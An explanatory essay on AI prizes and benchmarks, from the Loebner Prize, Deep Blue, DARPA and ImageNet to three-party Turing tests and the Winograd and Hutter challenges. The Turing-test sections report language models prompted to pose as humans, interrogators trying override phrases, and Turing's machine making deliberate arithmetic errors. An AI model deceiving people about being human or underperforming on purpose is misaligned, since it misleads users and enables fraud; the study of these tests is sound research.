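In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008), Dennett says that he chaired the prize committee for the second, third and fourth contests. He tried to repair the contest with a preliminary round, which he and Danny Bobrow drew up and modelled on the "school figures" that skaters once had to trace before their free skating. Programs would have to work out what pronouns referred to, or deal with arguments that left a premise unstated. Only those that did well would go on to the conversation round.

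Loebner turned the plan down, and Dennett, the committee's chairman, resigned. Dennett told the reporter in Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* that he had made a careful proposal to save the contest and received a summary rejection, so there was nothing else to do. Loebner (2001) wrote in *Re: Turing Test question* that the committee had resigned "en masse".

Dennett complained that strong laboratories had no reason to enter. A team might spend years on a program that really understood language and then lose to a hobbyist's, because the rules did not let judges test either program hard. He compared the contest to a race down a mountain won by the first car over the cliff. Salon's reporter thought of a reply only after their exchange, and wrote that a laboratory risked only embarrassment. But it would also lose the time spent preparing an entry, which Shieber had given as the reason researchers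 stayed away.

The school figures would probably have kept out whimsical nonsense. But they are the sort of limited task that Shieber distrusted, and programmers would no doubt have looked for tricks for handling pronouns. A more immediate problem is that with a strict pass mark, probably nobody would have reached the final in 1995, since even the best entrant in the 2016 Winograd contest got only 58 per cent of its pronouns right.

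Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted the contest to stop. In a 1995 post to an internet discussion group, which Salon reproduces, he called it an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign" and offered $100 to the first person who got Loebner to revoke the prize. Loebner reasoned that he would end the contest only when somebody won the gold medal, and that Minsky would then owe the winner $100. He jokingly announced that Minsky was now a cosponsor. Minsky's offer had a familiar weakness, which is that somebody could meet its terms by doing the opposite of what he wanted. The headlines of 1991 give some support to his complaint about publicity, but the complaint adds little to Shieber's argument about research.

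### What Deep Blue won

In 1980, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin endowed a threshold prize for chess, administered by Carnegie Mellon University. It offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a world champion, with smaller sums at lower levels. Belle, a machine from Bell Laboratories, earned $5,000 for reaching master strength in the early 1980s. The builders of Deep Thought received $10,000 in 1989 for its international master-level play, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. In May 1997 its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5. Team members Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane split the $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*.

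To choose a move, a program of this kind looks at its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. It gives each position at the end of a line a number for how good it looks. It then works backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best move. If *v*(*s*) is the value of position *s* for the player about to move, then

*v*(*s*) = max [−*v*(*s*′)],

where *s*′ ranges over the positions that one legal move can produce. The minus sign is there because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

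The difficulty is the number of positions. With about 35 legal moves at each turn, looking *d* single moves ahead means examining 35^*d* positions. AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* gives Deep Blue's top speed as 200 million positions a second. At that speed, three minutes of searching covers 36 billion positions, enough to look about seven moves ahead. A standard shortcut, alpha–beta pruning, skips lines that a sensible opponent would never allow. At best it reduces the work to roughly 2 × 35^(*d*/2) positions, so the same three minutes is enough to look about thirteen moves ahead.

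Shieber's condition about technology fits this case well. In 1980 programmers already knew how to search and prune, but they mostly lacked speed. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a critical article, holds that the builders relied above all on speed, and reports that an early version of the machine, from the mid-1980s, examined 50,000 positions a second. Campbell, however, told AI Business that after Kasparov won the first match in 1996, the team doubled the machine's speed but also built much more chess knowledge into its hardware. On the formula above, doubling the speed adds less than half a move of depth, so Campbell is probably right that the added knowledge mattered.

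The win met Fredkin's rule, but it was weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. Against an equally strong opponent, it would win at least two of three decisive games half the time.

Deep Blue's win did show that a machine can beat a chess champion without general intelligence, since Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. Douglas Hofstadter had speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. The win doesn't show that the machine thought as Kasparov did, or that its method would work outside games with fixed rules and a clear result. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. This is the same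 as Shieber's complaint about incidentals, and it applies here even though the prize met his condition about technology.

### A desert race

DARPA, the research agency of the United States Department of Defense, wanted vehicles that could drive themselves because Congress had set a target of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle was the fastest to complete a course of about 142 miles through the Mojave Desert within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started. The best, from Carnegie Mellon, travelled a little over seven miles, so DARPA did not award the prize.

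Anyone applying Shieber's test on the evening of DARPA's 2004 race could have called the prize premature. Nineteen months later DARPA ran the race again for $2 million, and five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford's winning car, Stanley, took just under seven hours, averaging about 19 miles an hour. All but one of the 23 starters went farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

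A bad first result is weak evidence of how far off a goal is. An autonomous vehicle fails at the first thing it can't handle, so a team can have most of the necessary parts and still stop at mile seven. The distance is closer to a measure of the worst remaining fault than a measure of progress. The threshold for winning also helped, because under Loebner's rules DARPA would have had to pay for seven miles, and teams might then have aimed for eight.

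The rules shaped what the teams built. DARPA handed over the route two hours before the start as a long list of satellite coordinates, and people on the Carnegie Mellon team used those hours to plan their vehicles' speeds in detail. Because there was no ordinary traffic, a vehicle could win without recognising a pedestrian or predicting what another driver would do, so the race did not test those abilities. DARPA added traffic in its 2007 Urban Challenge. Several veterans of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams went on to start Google's self-driving car project, so the contest contributed at least people and experience to later work.

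### Pictures and proteins

Shieber most disliked contests ranking their entries every time they were held, however weak the entries were. Two of the most influential contests did this, and neither depended on prize money.

The ImageNet challenge ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. The usual score was top-5 error, the share of test pictures for which the correct label was not among a program's five guesses. The winning error fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 per cent in 2011, mostly because entrants improved their hand-designed ways of describing an image. That looks very much like incremental progress on an existing method. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network, which learned its own descriptions from the pictures, and got 15.3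 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. With 100,000 test images, chance could account for only about a tenth of a percentage point of that gap. Within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

This counts against Shieber's claim that limited behavioural tests must be scientifically uninteresting. ImageNet was a narrow test, but it persuaded researchers to take up a general method that many had neglected. Shieber's worry about incidentals still has some merit. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on surface texture. A typical network classifies a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant as an elephant. Texture was a good enough clue for most of the contest's photographs, and entrants could not tell from the scoring that their programs were using it.

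CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, is a harder case for Shieber. Since 1994 its organisers have collected, every two years, proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Entrants receive only the sequence of amino acids and must predict the three-dimensional shape. The main score is

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4,

where *P*ₙ is the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within *n* ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In 2020 AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind, reached a median of 92.4 out of 100. The organisers regarded about 90 as comparable with laboratory methods.

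That was 26 years after the first contest, longer than Kremer or Fredkin had to wait, and the method depended on kinds of neural network that did not exist in 1994. By the springs argument, entrants should have spent those years perfecting tricks, and an excellent one was available, which was to find a related protein with a known structure and copy it. But the organisers assessed proteins with no known relative separately, and copying helped little with those. The best scores on them were poor for years, until AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 87.

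CASP's scores rose with partial progress of the right kind, while the Loebner Prize's did not reliably do so. A method that predicts half of a protein's structure correctly earns credit for that half in CASP, but a program that understands half of a conversation may seem less human than one that understands nothing and changes the subject. Shieber came close to this point when he wrote that the progress that mattered for flight did not show up as small improvements in height. He treated this as a fact about immature fields, but whether progress shows up in a contest's results depends at least as much on how the organisers keep score.

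His conditions therefore explain success better than they predict failure. Kremer's, Fredkin's and DARPA's prizes all had a definite task and enough existing science, and all three paid out. He was also right about the Loebner Prize, whose winners were still using hand-written patterns in 2019. ImageNet meets his condition about technology only in hindsight, because neural networks of that general type had existed since the 1980s but few vision researchers in 2010 would have expected them to succeed. CASP doesn't meet it at all. A far-off goal seems to be risky mainly when entrants can raise their scores with simple tricks.

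### Did the prizes cause the progress?

A contest can come just before a breakthrough without having caused it. IBM spent far more on Deep Blue than the $100,000 prize and had its own reasons to want the publicity. AlphaFold 2 was trained on a public archive of well over 100,000 protein structures, which biologists had built for other purposes. ImageNet's labelled pictures may have mattered more than its ranking of contestants.

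Shieber's second condition makes the question harder. If sponsors choose tasks just beyond current technology, they choose the tasks that somebody was likely to solve soon anyway. Suppose we compare fields that had a prize with fields that did not. The difference in inventions is then

observed difference = effect of the prize + difference that would have existed without it,

and a well-chosen prize makes the last term large.

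Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas reduced this problem in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012) by studying the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which offered medals and money for farm machinery at its annual shows between 1839 and 1939. For part of that time, the society rotated its prizes through the types of machine on a fixed schedule. The schedule did not depend on how quickly inventors were improving each type, so the last term should be small.

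The prizes attracted many more entries and were associated with better patents at around the same time, especially under the rotation scheme. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas concluded that inventors switching from other work could not explain the increase. This is about as good as historical evidence on the question gets, but it is not an experiment, because the society chose the rotation. Patent records also leave out unpatented improvements.

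They also found that medals had more effect than money. A medal from a respected society helped sell ploughs, much as first place in ImageNet helped win over other researchers. Cash can still matter to some people. MacCready said he became interested in human-powered flight because he owed about $100,000 and noticed that Kremer's £50,000 prize would nearly cover it.

Some evidence also supports the kind of award Shieber preferred, which honours work already done. In *Prizes, Publicity and Patents* (2013), Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas studied the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London, where juries gave medals to inventions. American patenting in the winning technologies afterwards rose by about 40 per cent relative to other technologies at the exhibition. Publicity is a plausible reason, but good juries would also tend to pick technologies that were likely to develop anyway, so the medals may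 have caused only part of the increase.

We can't learn much about premature prizes from either study. Victorian engineers already knew how to build a reaper or a steam engine, and a prize gave them a reason to build a better one. We would need a comparable record of prizes for things that nobody yet knew how to make, but sponsors have offered too few of those, and their terms have differed too much, to repeat the analysis.

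## What did conversation contests show once machines could converse?

On 6 and 7 June 2014, Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah ran Turing tests at the Royal Society in London. The winner was Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that plays a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and had been runner-up in several Loebner contests. Each of the 30 judges chatted with it once, for five minutes, while also exchanging messages with a hidden human on the other half of the screen. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that Eugene had convinced 33 per cent of the judges that it was human, and that no program had passed the test before.

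### Ten judges out of thirty

Under the university's rule, a program passes if judges mistake it for a human more than 30 per cent of the time. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, derive this pass mark from Turing's 70 per cent forecast. Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, objected that Turing never meant the forecast as a pass mark. According to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, he also argued that five minutes was too short, that playing a foreign child bent the rules, and that PARRY had fooled 48 per cent of psychiatrists in 1972.

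Warwick had tried to answer such critics in the press release by saying that earlier contests had set topics in advance, while his had unrestricted conversation, more simultaneous comparisons and an independent adjudicator. That answers the objection about *PC Therapist*, which fooled half its judges in 1991 on a declared topic, but not the objection to the pass mark. On timing, Warwick and Shah reply that Turing specified five minutes, but he did so in the same forecast. Turing's later remark that a "considerable portion" of a non-expert jury must be taken in supports them better because it is a condition for passing, although he put no number on it.

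The score was also weaker than the announcement suggested. Judges could mark each partner as human, machine or unsure, and Warwick and Shah counted "unsure" as a failure to identify the machine. Of the ten judges in the 33 per cent, six called Eugene human and four were unsure, so 20 per cent of all the judges thought it was human.

Unlike Turing's interrogator, a judge at the Royal Society could call both players human. Four did, even though the organisers had told them one was a machine. Only three judges rated Eugene as more human than the person beside it, and seven gave both the same label. If those seven had tossed a coin to choose between the two, Eugene would have won an average of 3 + 7/2 = 6.5 of its 30 comparisons, or about 22 per cent.

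Shanahan's complaint about the persona is fair, but the transcripts suggest that the persona was only part of the trick. Eugene rarely explained who it was, and one judge took it for an adult native speaker of English. But in all ten transcripts it asked where the judge lived or what the judge did for a living, and four contain the sentence "And I forgot to ask you where you are from". Each judge had only one conversation with Eugene, so none could notice the repetition.

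### Twenty minutes with Alexa

In Amazon's Alexa Prize, university teams built programs, which Amazon called socialbots, that talked with customers and did not have to deceive anyone. A customer who said "Alexa, let's chat" reached one of these programs and could stop at any time. Alexa then asked for a rating from 1 to 5. *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) gives the question as "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" The rating measures whether people enjoyed the conversation, and a program can make a conversation enjoyable without understanding much of it.

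*Athena 2.0* (2021), a paper by a team from the fourth contest, reports that only about 20 per cent of users gave a rating, and that many people started a chat by accident and left after a turn or two.

No team ever earned the $1 million grant, which required 20 minutes of conversation and an average rating of at least 4.0. Amazon used panels of judges for the finals. The table combines the panels' scores, from *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), with customers' ratings from *Athena 2.0* and from Amazon's account of the first contest, *Conversational AI* (2018).

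| Year and stage | Raters | Average rating | Length of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, semi-finals, all 15 socialbots | Customers | 2.87 | 1 min 35 s (median) |
| 2017, final, winner Sounding Board | Panel | 3.17 | 10 min 22 s (average) |
| 2018, final, winner Gunrock | Panel | 3.1 | 9 min 59 s (average) |
| 2021, semi-finals, all socialbots | Customers | 3.41 | About 2 min (median) |

Customers' ratings rose, but their conversations barely got longer. The median conversation already lasted 128 seconds in 2018, according to *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018).

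The 2017 error rates help explain why it was so hard to sustain a conversation for 20 minutes. Just before the final, Amazon's analysts judged 11.21 per cent of the finalists' replies incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. The finalists' median conversation had 11 turns and lasted 1 minute 53 seconds. At that pace, a 20-minute conversation would have taken about 117 turns, and the customer would have heard roughly 13 bad replies.

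Athena's designers built the prize's two criteria directly into their program. To decide which topics to bring up, they gave each one a score:

score of a topic = sum over rated conversations of (utterances on the topic × rating of the conversation).

Under this formula, twenty utterances in a conversation that the customer rated 2 count as much as ten in one rated 4. With it, conversations became longer and the average rating in the team's comparison rose from 3.85 to 4.02. The grant required a rating just below that, so the 20 minutes were probably the harder half of the target. But the program had become better at choosing subjects that people liked, and the score doesn't measure whether it also discussed them better.

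### A choice between a person and a language model

By the time of the last Alexa contest, in 2023, anyone could talk to a large language model. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen had people chat with one partner at a time and decide whether it was human. With its best prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 was judged human in 49.7 per cent of games, against 22 per cent for ELIZA and 66 per cent for real people. In the much larger game *Human or Not*, over 1.5 million people had two-minute chats. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports that players guessed correctly 68 per cent of the time overall and 60 per cent when the partner was a program.

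A judge who talks to only one partner can call everyone human when unsure. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, therefore moved to Turing's three-party arrangement. They first reported the results in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), and later published a fuller journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026).

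They recruited 126 undergraduates and, as a separate replication, 158 paid volunteers from the online platform Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had a split screen, with a person on one side and a program on the other, and up to five minutes to question both. The programs delayed each reply by a time that depended on message length. After exclusions there were 1,023 games, with a median of 8 messages in 4.2 minutes.

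Two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, played under two prompts. The plain prompt contained the game's instructions, recent news, and a statement that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the program as the human.

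| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 72.8% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56.3% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 27.7% | 42.1% | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21.6% |

GPT-4o's low score may understate what the model can do, because it never received the persona prompt in this experiment. In an earlier one-partner test that Jones and Bergen cite, GPT-4o with a persona passed as human 77 per cent of the time. The experiment included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were trying. If they had been guessing, ELIZA would have scored about 50 per cent, as would every other system.

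Jones and Bergen counted a program as passing if its score was not significantly below 50 per cent. With *n* games and the usual 5 per cent significance level, a program fails only if its score is below about

0.5 − 0.82/√*n*.

For 76 games the pass mark is 41 per cent, so GPT-4.5 passed with the Prolific group even on the plain prompt. For 1,000 games the pass mark would be 47 per cent. A small study is therefore easier to pass than a large one, when it should be harder.

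GPT-4.5's 73 per cent doesn't depend on this weakness, because it is well above chance in both groups. But it is odd to call the model indistinguishable from a person at that score, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem, so a successful program may match the interrogators' expectations better than most people do. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if someone had also told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

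### What the judges asked and what they relied on

Turing imagined interrogators setting sums and chess problems, but in the five-minute games interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning only 12 per cent of the time. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19 per cent, and tested whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather, in 13 per cent.

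Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches, perhaps because models have so much human writing on these subjects to imitate. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a stock phrase for overriding a model's instructions. Weintraub had likewise suggested using gibberish to expose *PC Therapist*. Few of the 2025 interrogators tried it, so those who did may have been more skilful.

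When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style (27 per cent) and the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). The persona prompt had instructed the models on both. Interrogators were more accurate when they judged a witness by how directly it handled questions and by what it didn't know. One correctly chose a witness who "didn't know something that any AI should know". Turing had also foreseen that a machine would have to make arithmetic mistakes deliberately. In his sample dialogue, the player takes thirty seconds over an addition and gets it wrong.

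Some people even chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI system. Evasive replies that had once suited ELIZA's role as a therapist could now seem human because people had become used to polite and helpful chatbots.

### Longer tests and other judges

Because five minutes is a short time, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and games fixed at 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the same persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of 150 games and LLaMa 56 per cent of 151, while ELIZA fell to 17 per cent. GPT-5's lower score could reflect the extra time or the change of model. LLaMa, which was used in both experiments, is the fairer comparison. It dropped from 65 to 56 per cent among Prolific participants, but with these sample sizes a nine-point gap could easily be chance.

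Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which makes up much less of the training data and has an everyday form very different from the written one. The 36 judges could ask whatever they liked, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. GPT-5.2 still passed, with 17 judges right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided at the end.

Although the games lasted a long time, judges typically asked only about five questions. The 15-minute American games involved more talk, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. The formula above also implies that, with only 36 games, a program could pass with a score of 37 per cent.

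Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. In the Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen left that to the model by giving it the human players' instructions and asking it to write its own prompt. They added only a limit that matched its answers to the length of the human's. The limit removed one obvious clue, but the rest of the performance came from the prompt the model wrote.

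Judges in Finland relied on language, above all colloquial Finnish, more than on any other clue. They based 58 of their 178 verdicts after individual questions on it, and these verdicts were wrong much more often than right. The judges did better when they tested for known weaknesses of language models.

Judges who know the person being imitated should, in principle, be harder to fool. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system from ten years of one author's messages and asked 20 of the author's friends and colleagues to tell it apart from the author. They chose the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. The system won seven of another ten rounds against a friend who was imitating the author. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the study doesn't show whether acquaintances are good judges.

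Machines have done less well in other tests. Jones and Bergen cite two three-party experiments with older models in which people spotted the program more than 90 per cent of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people chose between real group discussions and model-generated ones, and were right 61 per cent of the time. A stricter test may come from a $20,000 bet between the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. According to The Conversation's *A computer beating humans and passing Turing's test wasn't a fair fight*, a program must convince two of three judges and also outrank the human participants for humanness.

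### What a pass is evidence of

A pass in these experiments means that particular judges, in a set time, could not reliably identify a model with a particular prompt. The undergraduates picked LLaMa as the human less often than the Prolific volunteers did, possibly because they could ask a fellow student about campus life. No one has shown that experts with an hour, money at stake and feedback on their mistakes would do equally badly.

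The limited result still matters for fraud and manipulation. In 2023 Dennett warned about "counterfeit people", a phrase Jones and Bergen borrow for models that can stand in for a person in a short conversation. Their interrogators knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine and were trying to identify it. Someone who answers a message from a stranger usually has no such warning, and no real person to compare the sender with. But a fraudster eventually has to ask for something, and the request may expose the deception even if the small talk did not.

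Segersven and Henttonen think a pass also demonstrates real competence at talking like a member of a particular community. Since communities differ, a model may pass in one and fail in another. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model got the slang and the facts right but was unconvincing on fear and the discipline of training.

Two results strongly suggest that the score does not measure intelligence. GPT-4.5's score rose from 36 to 73 per cent when the experimenters changed its instructions, although its abilities stayed the same. GPT-4o can write programs and explain physics, but with the plain prompt it did no better than a chatbot from the 1960s.

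Jones and Bergen accept that the test now measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence, but they deny that tricks of style can explain a pass. They argue that a model may fail for superficial reasons, but to succeed it has to seem more human than a real person about half the time. Results from older programs support this argument. ELIZA used evasions and Eugene used a persona, and when compared with a real person, each was judged to be the human only a little over 20 per cent of the time. To exceed half, a program seems to need to follow what the other person is saying, a considerable ability that the chatbots that won the Loebner Prize lacked. Interrogators who mostly make small talk are unlikely to find out how much reasoning goes with it.

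## Did the proposed replacements for the Turing test resist shortcuts?

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a test without conversation. He developed it the next year with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who later helped to run the contest. Davis and colleagues objected that Turing's game depends on deception, because a machine has to assume a false identity to answer a question such as "How tall are you?" They also found few straight answers in transcripts of the Loebner contests. Their test offers two answers to each question, so a program cannot evade the question and anyone can mark the result.

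The Hutter Prize, which began in 2006, is even less like a conversation. Entrants compress a fixed extract from Wikipedia and win by beating the smallest size so far by a set margin. A program can still take shortcuts in a contest that, like these two, has no judge to charm.

### The trophy and the suitcase

Each Winograd schema pairs two versions of the same sentence, and swapping a word or two between them changes what a pronoun refers to. The first sentence of the best-known pair is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if we change "big" to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Both sentences have the same grammar, which allows "it" to refer to either noun. A reader chooses correctly by knowing that a thing doesn't fit when it is too large or its container is too small.

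This pairing defeats any trick that ignores the word that changes. A program that goes only by word order, or only by how often people write about trophies, must give the same answer to both versions, so it gets exactly one right and scores 50 per cent.

To do better, a program has to use the changed word, and Levesque and his co-authors thought word statistics would help little with that. In another of their pairs, Joan thanks Susan for all the help she had "given" or "received". The two verbs appear in similar contexts, so counting the words near them in a large collection of text shouldn't reveal who "she" is. Davis and colleagues called such questions "Google-proof".

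Good schemas are hard to write. One rejected pair says that some women stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program can match the words and ignore the rest of the sentence. Other drafts are too ambiguous. If Frank was jealous when Bill said that he had won, Bill is clearly the winner, but if Frank was pleased, either of them could be. The designers estimated that writing about 100 schemas would take a week or two.

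They expected success to come from programs with an explicit store of knowledge about space, time, emotions and so on. If statistical methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it". They also thought that a system using statistics alone would go against the spirit of the test, but the rules did nothing to exclude one.

### The 2016 contest

The contest of July 2016 provided less evidence about schemas than its name suggests. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, explain that writing schemas is harder than collecting ordinary pronoun problems. The organisers therefore took most of the first-round problems from existing books. In one example, a donkey wishes that a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did". A sentence like this needn't have a twin, so a program that ignores most of the words may do better than chance. The organisers kept the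 schemas for the second round, which no program reached, so none ever attempted them for the $25,000 prize.

To win, a program had to reach the 90 per cent pass mark and come within five points of human performance. People had scored above 90 per cent on the same problems, while the six programs scored between 32 and 58 per cent. Quan Liu, of the University of Science and Technology of China, got the top score only after the organisers corrected unexpected punctuation in the input files. With the original files, his best program scored 48 per cent.

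His 58 per cent is 35 correct answers out of 60. Someone tossing a coin on 60 two-way questions would do at least that well about one time in eight. Guessing was somewhat less likely to succeed here because some problems, such as the donkey's, had three possible answers. But this was the best of six scores, so it is weak evidence that any program could do more than guess.

### How language models passed 90 per cent

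Within three years, programs reached 90 per cent. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original collection of schemas to 2018, when a system got 57.1 per cent of 285 questions right. That is no higher than Liu's score, but it came from many more questions, and random guessing would do that well only about once in a hundred attempts. In 2019 a version of RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, scored 90.1 per cent.

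Such a model begins by learning to predict missing words in an enormous amount of text. Experimenters can then put each candidate in place of the pronoun and compare the probabilities that the model gives to

"… because **the trophy** is too big" and "… because **the suitcase** is too big".

The more probable sentence supplies the answer. RoBERTa's developers had trained it on general text, and other researchers fine-tuned it for the schemas by training it further on solved examples of the task. The challenge's designers had deliberately provided no training examples, but other people could write their own.

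Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had crowd workers write about 44,000 problems for a collection called *WinoGrande* (2019). They also looked for a kind of bias that pairing sentences can't remove. Suppose that in sentences about somebody who loves one toy and ignores another, the workers nearly always call the loved toy "exciting" and the ignored one "dull". Changing "exciting" to "dull" flips the correct answer, but a program that matches pleasant words with pleasant words flips its answer too, so it gets both versions right without knowing anything about toys. Each sentence may look fine by itself, because the pattern shows up only across many of them.

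*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes the filter that Sakaguchi's team used against such patterns:

1. RoBERTa turns each sentence into a list of numbers.
2. The filter trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the collection. Each can only add up the numbers with different weights.
3. It discards sentences that more than 75 per cent of the classifiers answer correctly.
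4. It repeats the process on what remains.

This left 12,282 sentences, a little over a quarter of the collection. The best model scored 79.1 per cent on the new test, compared with over 90 per cent on the original schemas, while people scored 94 per cent, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). The drop does not show how much of the earlier score came from bias, because the filter used RoBERTa's numerical representations of the sentences to decide which were too easy, so similar models were bound to do worse on the rest. The filter may also have removed sentences that were easy because RoBERTa represented their meaning well. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande after seeing a few examples.

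Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, who had organised the challenge, acknowledge its defeat in their paper's title. They write only that schemas "seem to require" common-sense knowledge. They attribute the high scores to pretrained models fine-tuned on problems of this kind, and see the challenge's lasting contributions in the research it prompted. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* compares the outcome with the Turing test, since programs could exploit weaknesses in both without human-level intelligence. Asking for an explanation as well as an answer might help, but offering a choice of explanations makes the questions even harder to write, and letting programs compose their own would require a judge, as the Turing test does.

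Whether the models took a shortcut depends on what we mean by word statistics. In 2012 the designers were thinking mainly of counts of words that occur together. RoBERTa processes the whole sentence, and to predict its words well it may need something like the knowledge that large objects don't fit into small ones, so a correct answer about the trophy doesn't show that such knowledge is missing. The inference from good answers on schemas to common sense in general failed because a program can learn to answer one kind of question well from 40,000 examples.

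### Why better prediction gives a shorter file

Marcus Hutter, an artificial intelligence theorist, founded and funds the Hutter Prize. His first contest used 100 million bytes of Wikipedia and a nominal fund of €50,000. In 2020 he multiplied both by ten. The current file, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of a Wikipedia snapshot, and an entry has to reproduce every character.

An ordinary text file uses eight bits for each character, however predictable the character is. A good compressor uses few bits for likely characters and more for unlikely ones. If it assigns the next character probability *p*, it encodes that character in about −log₂ *p* bits.

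In the trophy sentence, the word after "because it's too" is "big". A program that has learned something about packing might give "big" a probability of 1/4, so encoding the word would take 2 bits. A program that uses only word frequencies in English might give it a probability of 1/4,096, so encoding it would take 12 bits, 10 more than with the better prediction.

The usual method is arithmetic coding. Picture a line from 0 to 1, divided into slices whose widths are the probabilities of the possible first symbols. The compressor takes the slice for the symbol that actually occurs, divides it in the same way for the second symbol, and carries on to the end. The final slice is as wide as all the probabilities multiplied together, and the compressor only has to record one point inside it. A narrower slice needs a more precise point, so the cost is

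total bits ≈ −log₂ *p*₁ − log₂ *p*₂ − … − log₂ *p*ₙ.

The decompressor makes the same predictions, divides the line in the same places and reads off the symbols. The relation also works in reverse. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) shows that even gzip, an everyday compression program, can generate text.

### Why the program's size counts

If only the compressed file counted, an entrant could submit a "decompressor" that contained enwik9 and printed it, with an empty archive. Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* uses this example to explain why the score has to include the software:

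total size = size of the program + size of the text as that program encodes it.

The official rules of the Hutter Prize count the size of the compressor plus that of a self-extracting archive, which contains the decompressor. Unlike most other contests, the prize therefore doesn't need a hidden test set. A program may contain any amount of the answer, but every byte adds to the total size being scored.

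A large language model scores very badly under the same rule. *Language Modeling Is Compression*, which Hutter co-wrote, tested Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters from Google's DeepMind. Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, but it compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 per cent for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC. On enwik9 it needed 0.664 bits per byte, which gives a file of 83 megabytes (MB), well below the prize record. But at two bytes each, its parameters take up 140 gigabytes. With those included, the compressed text is about 140 times as large as the original.

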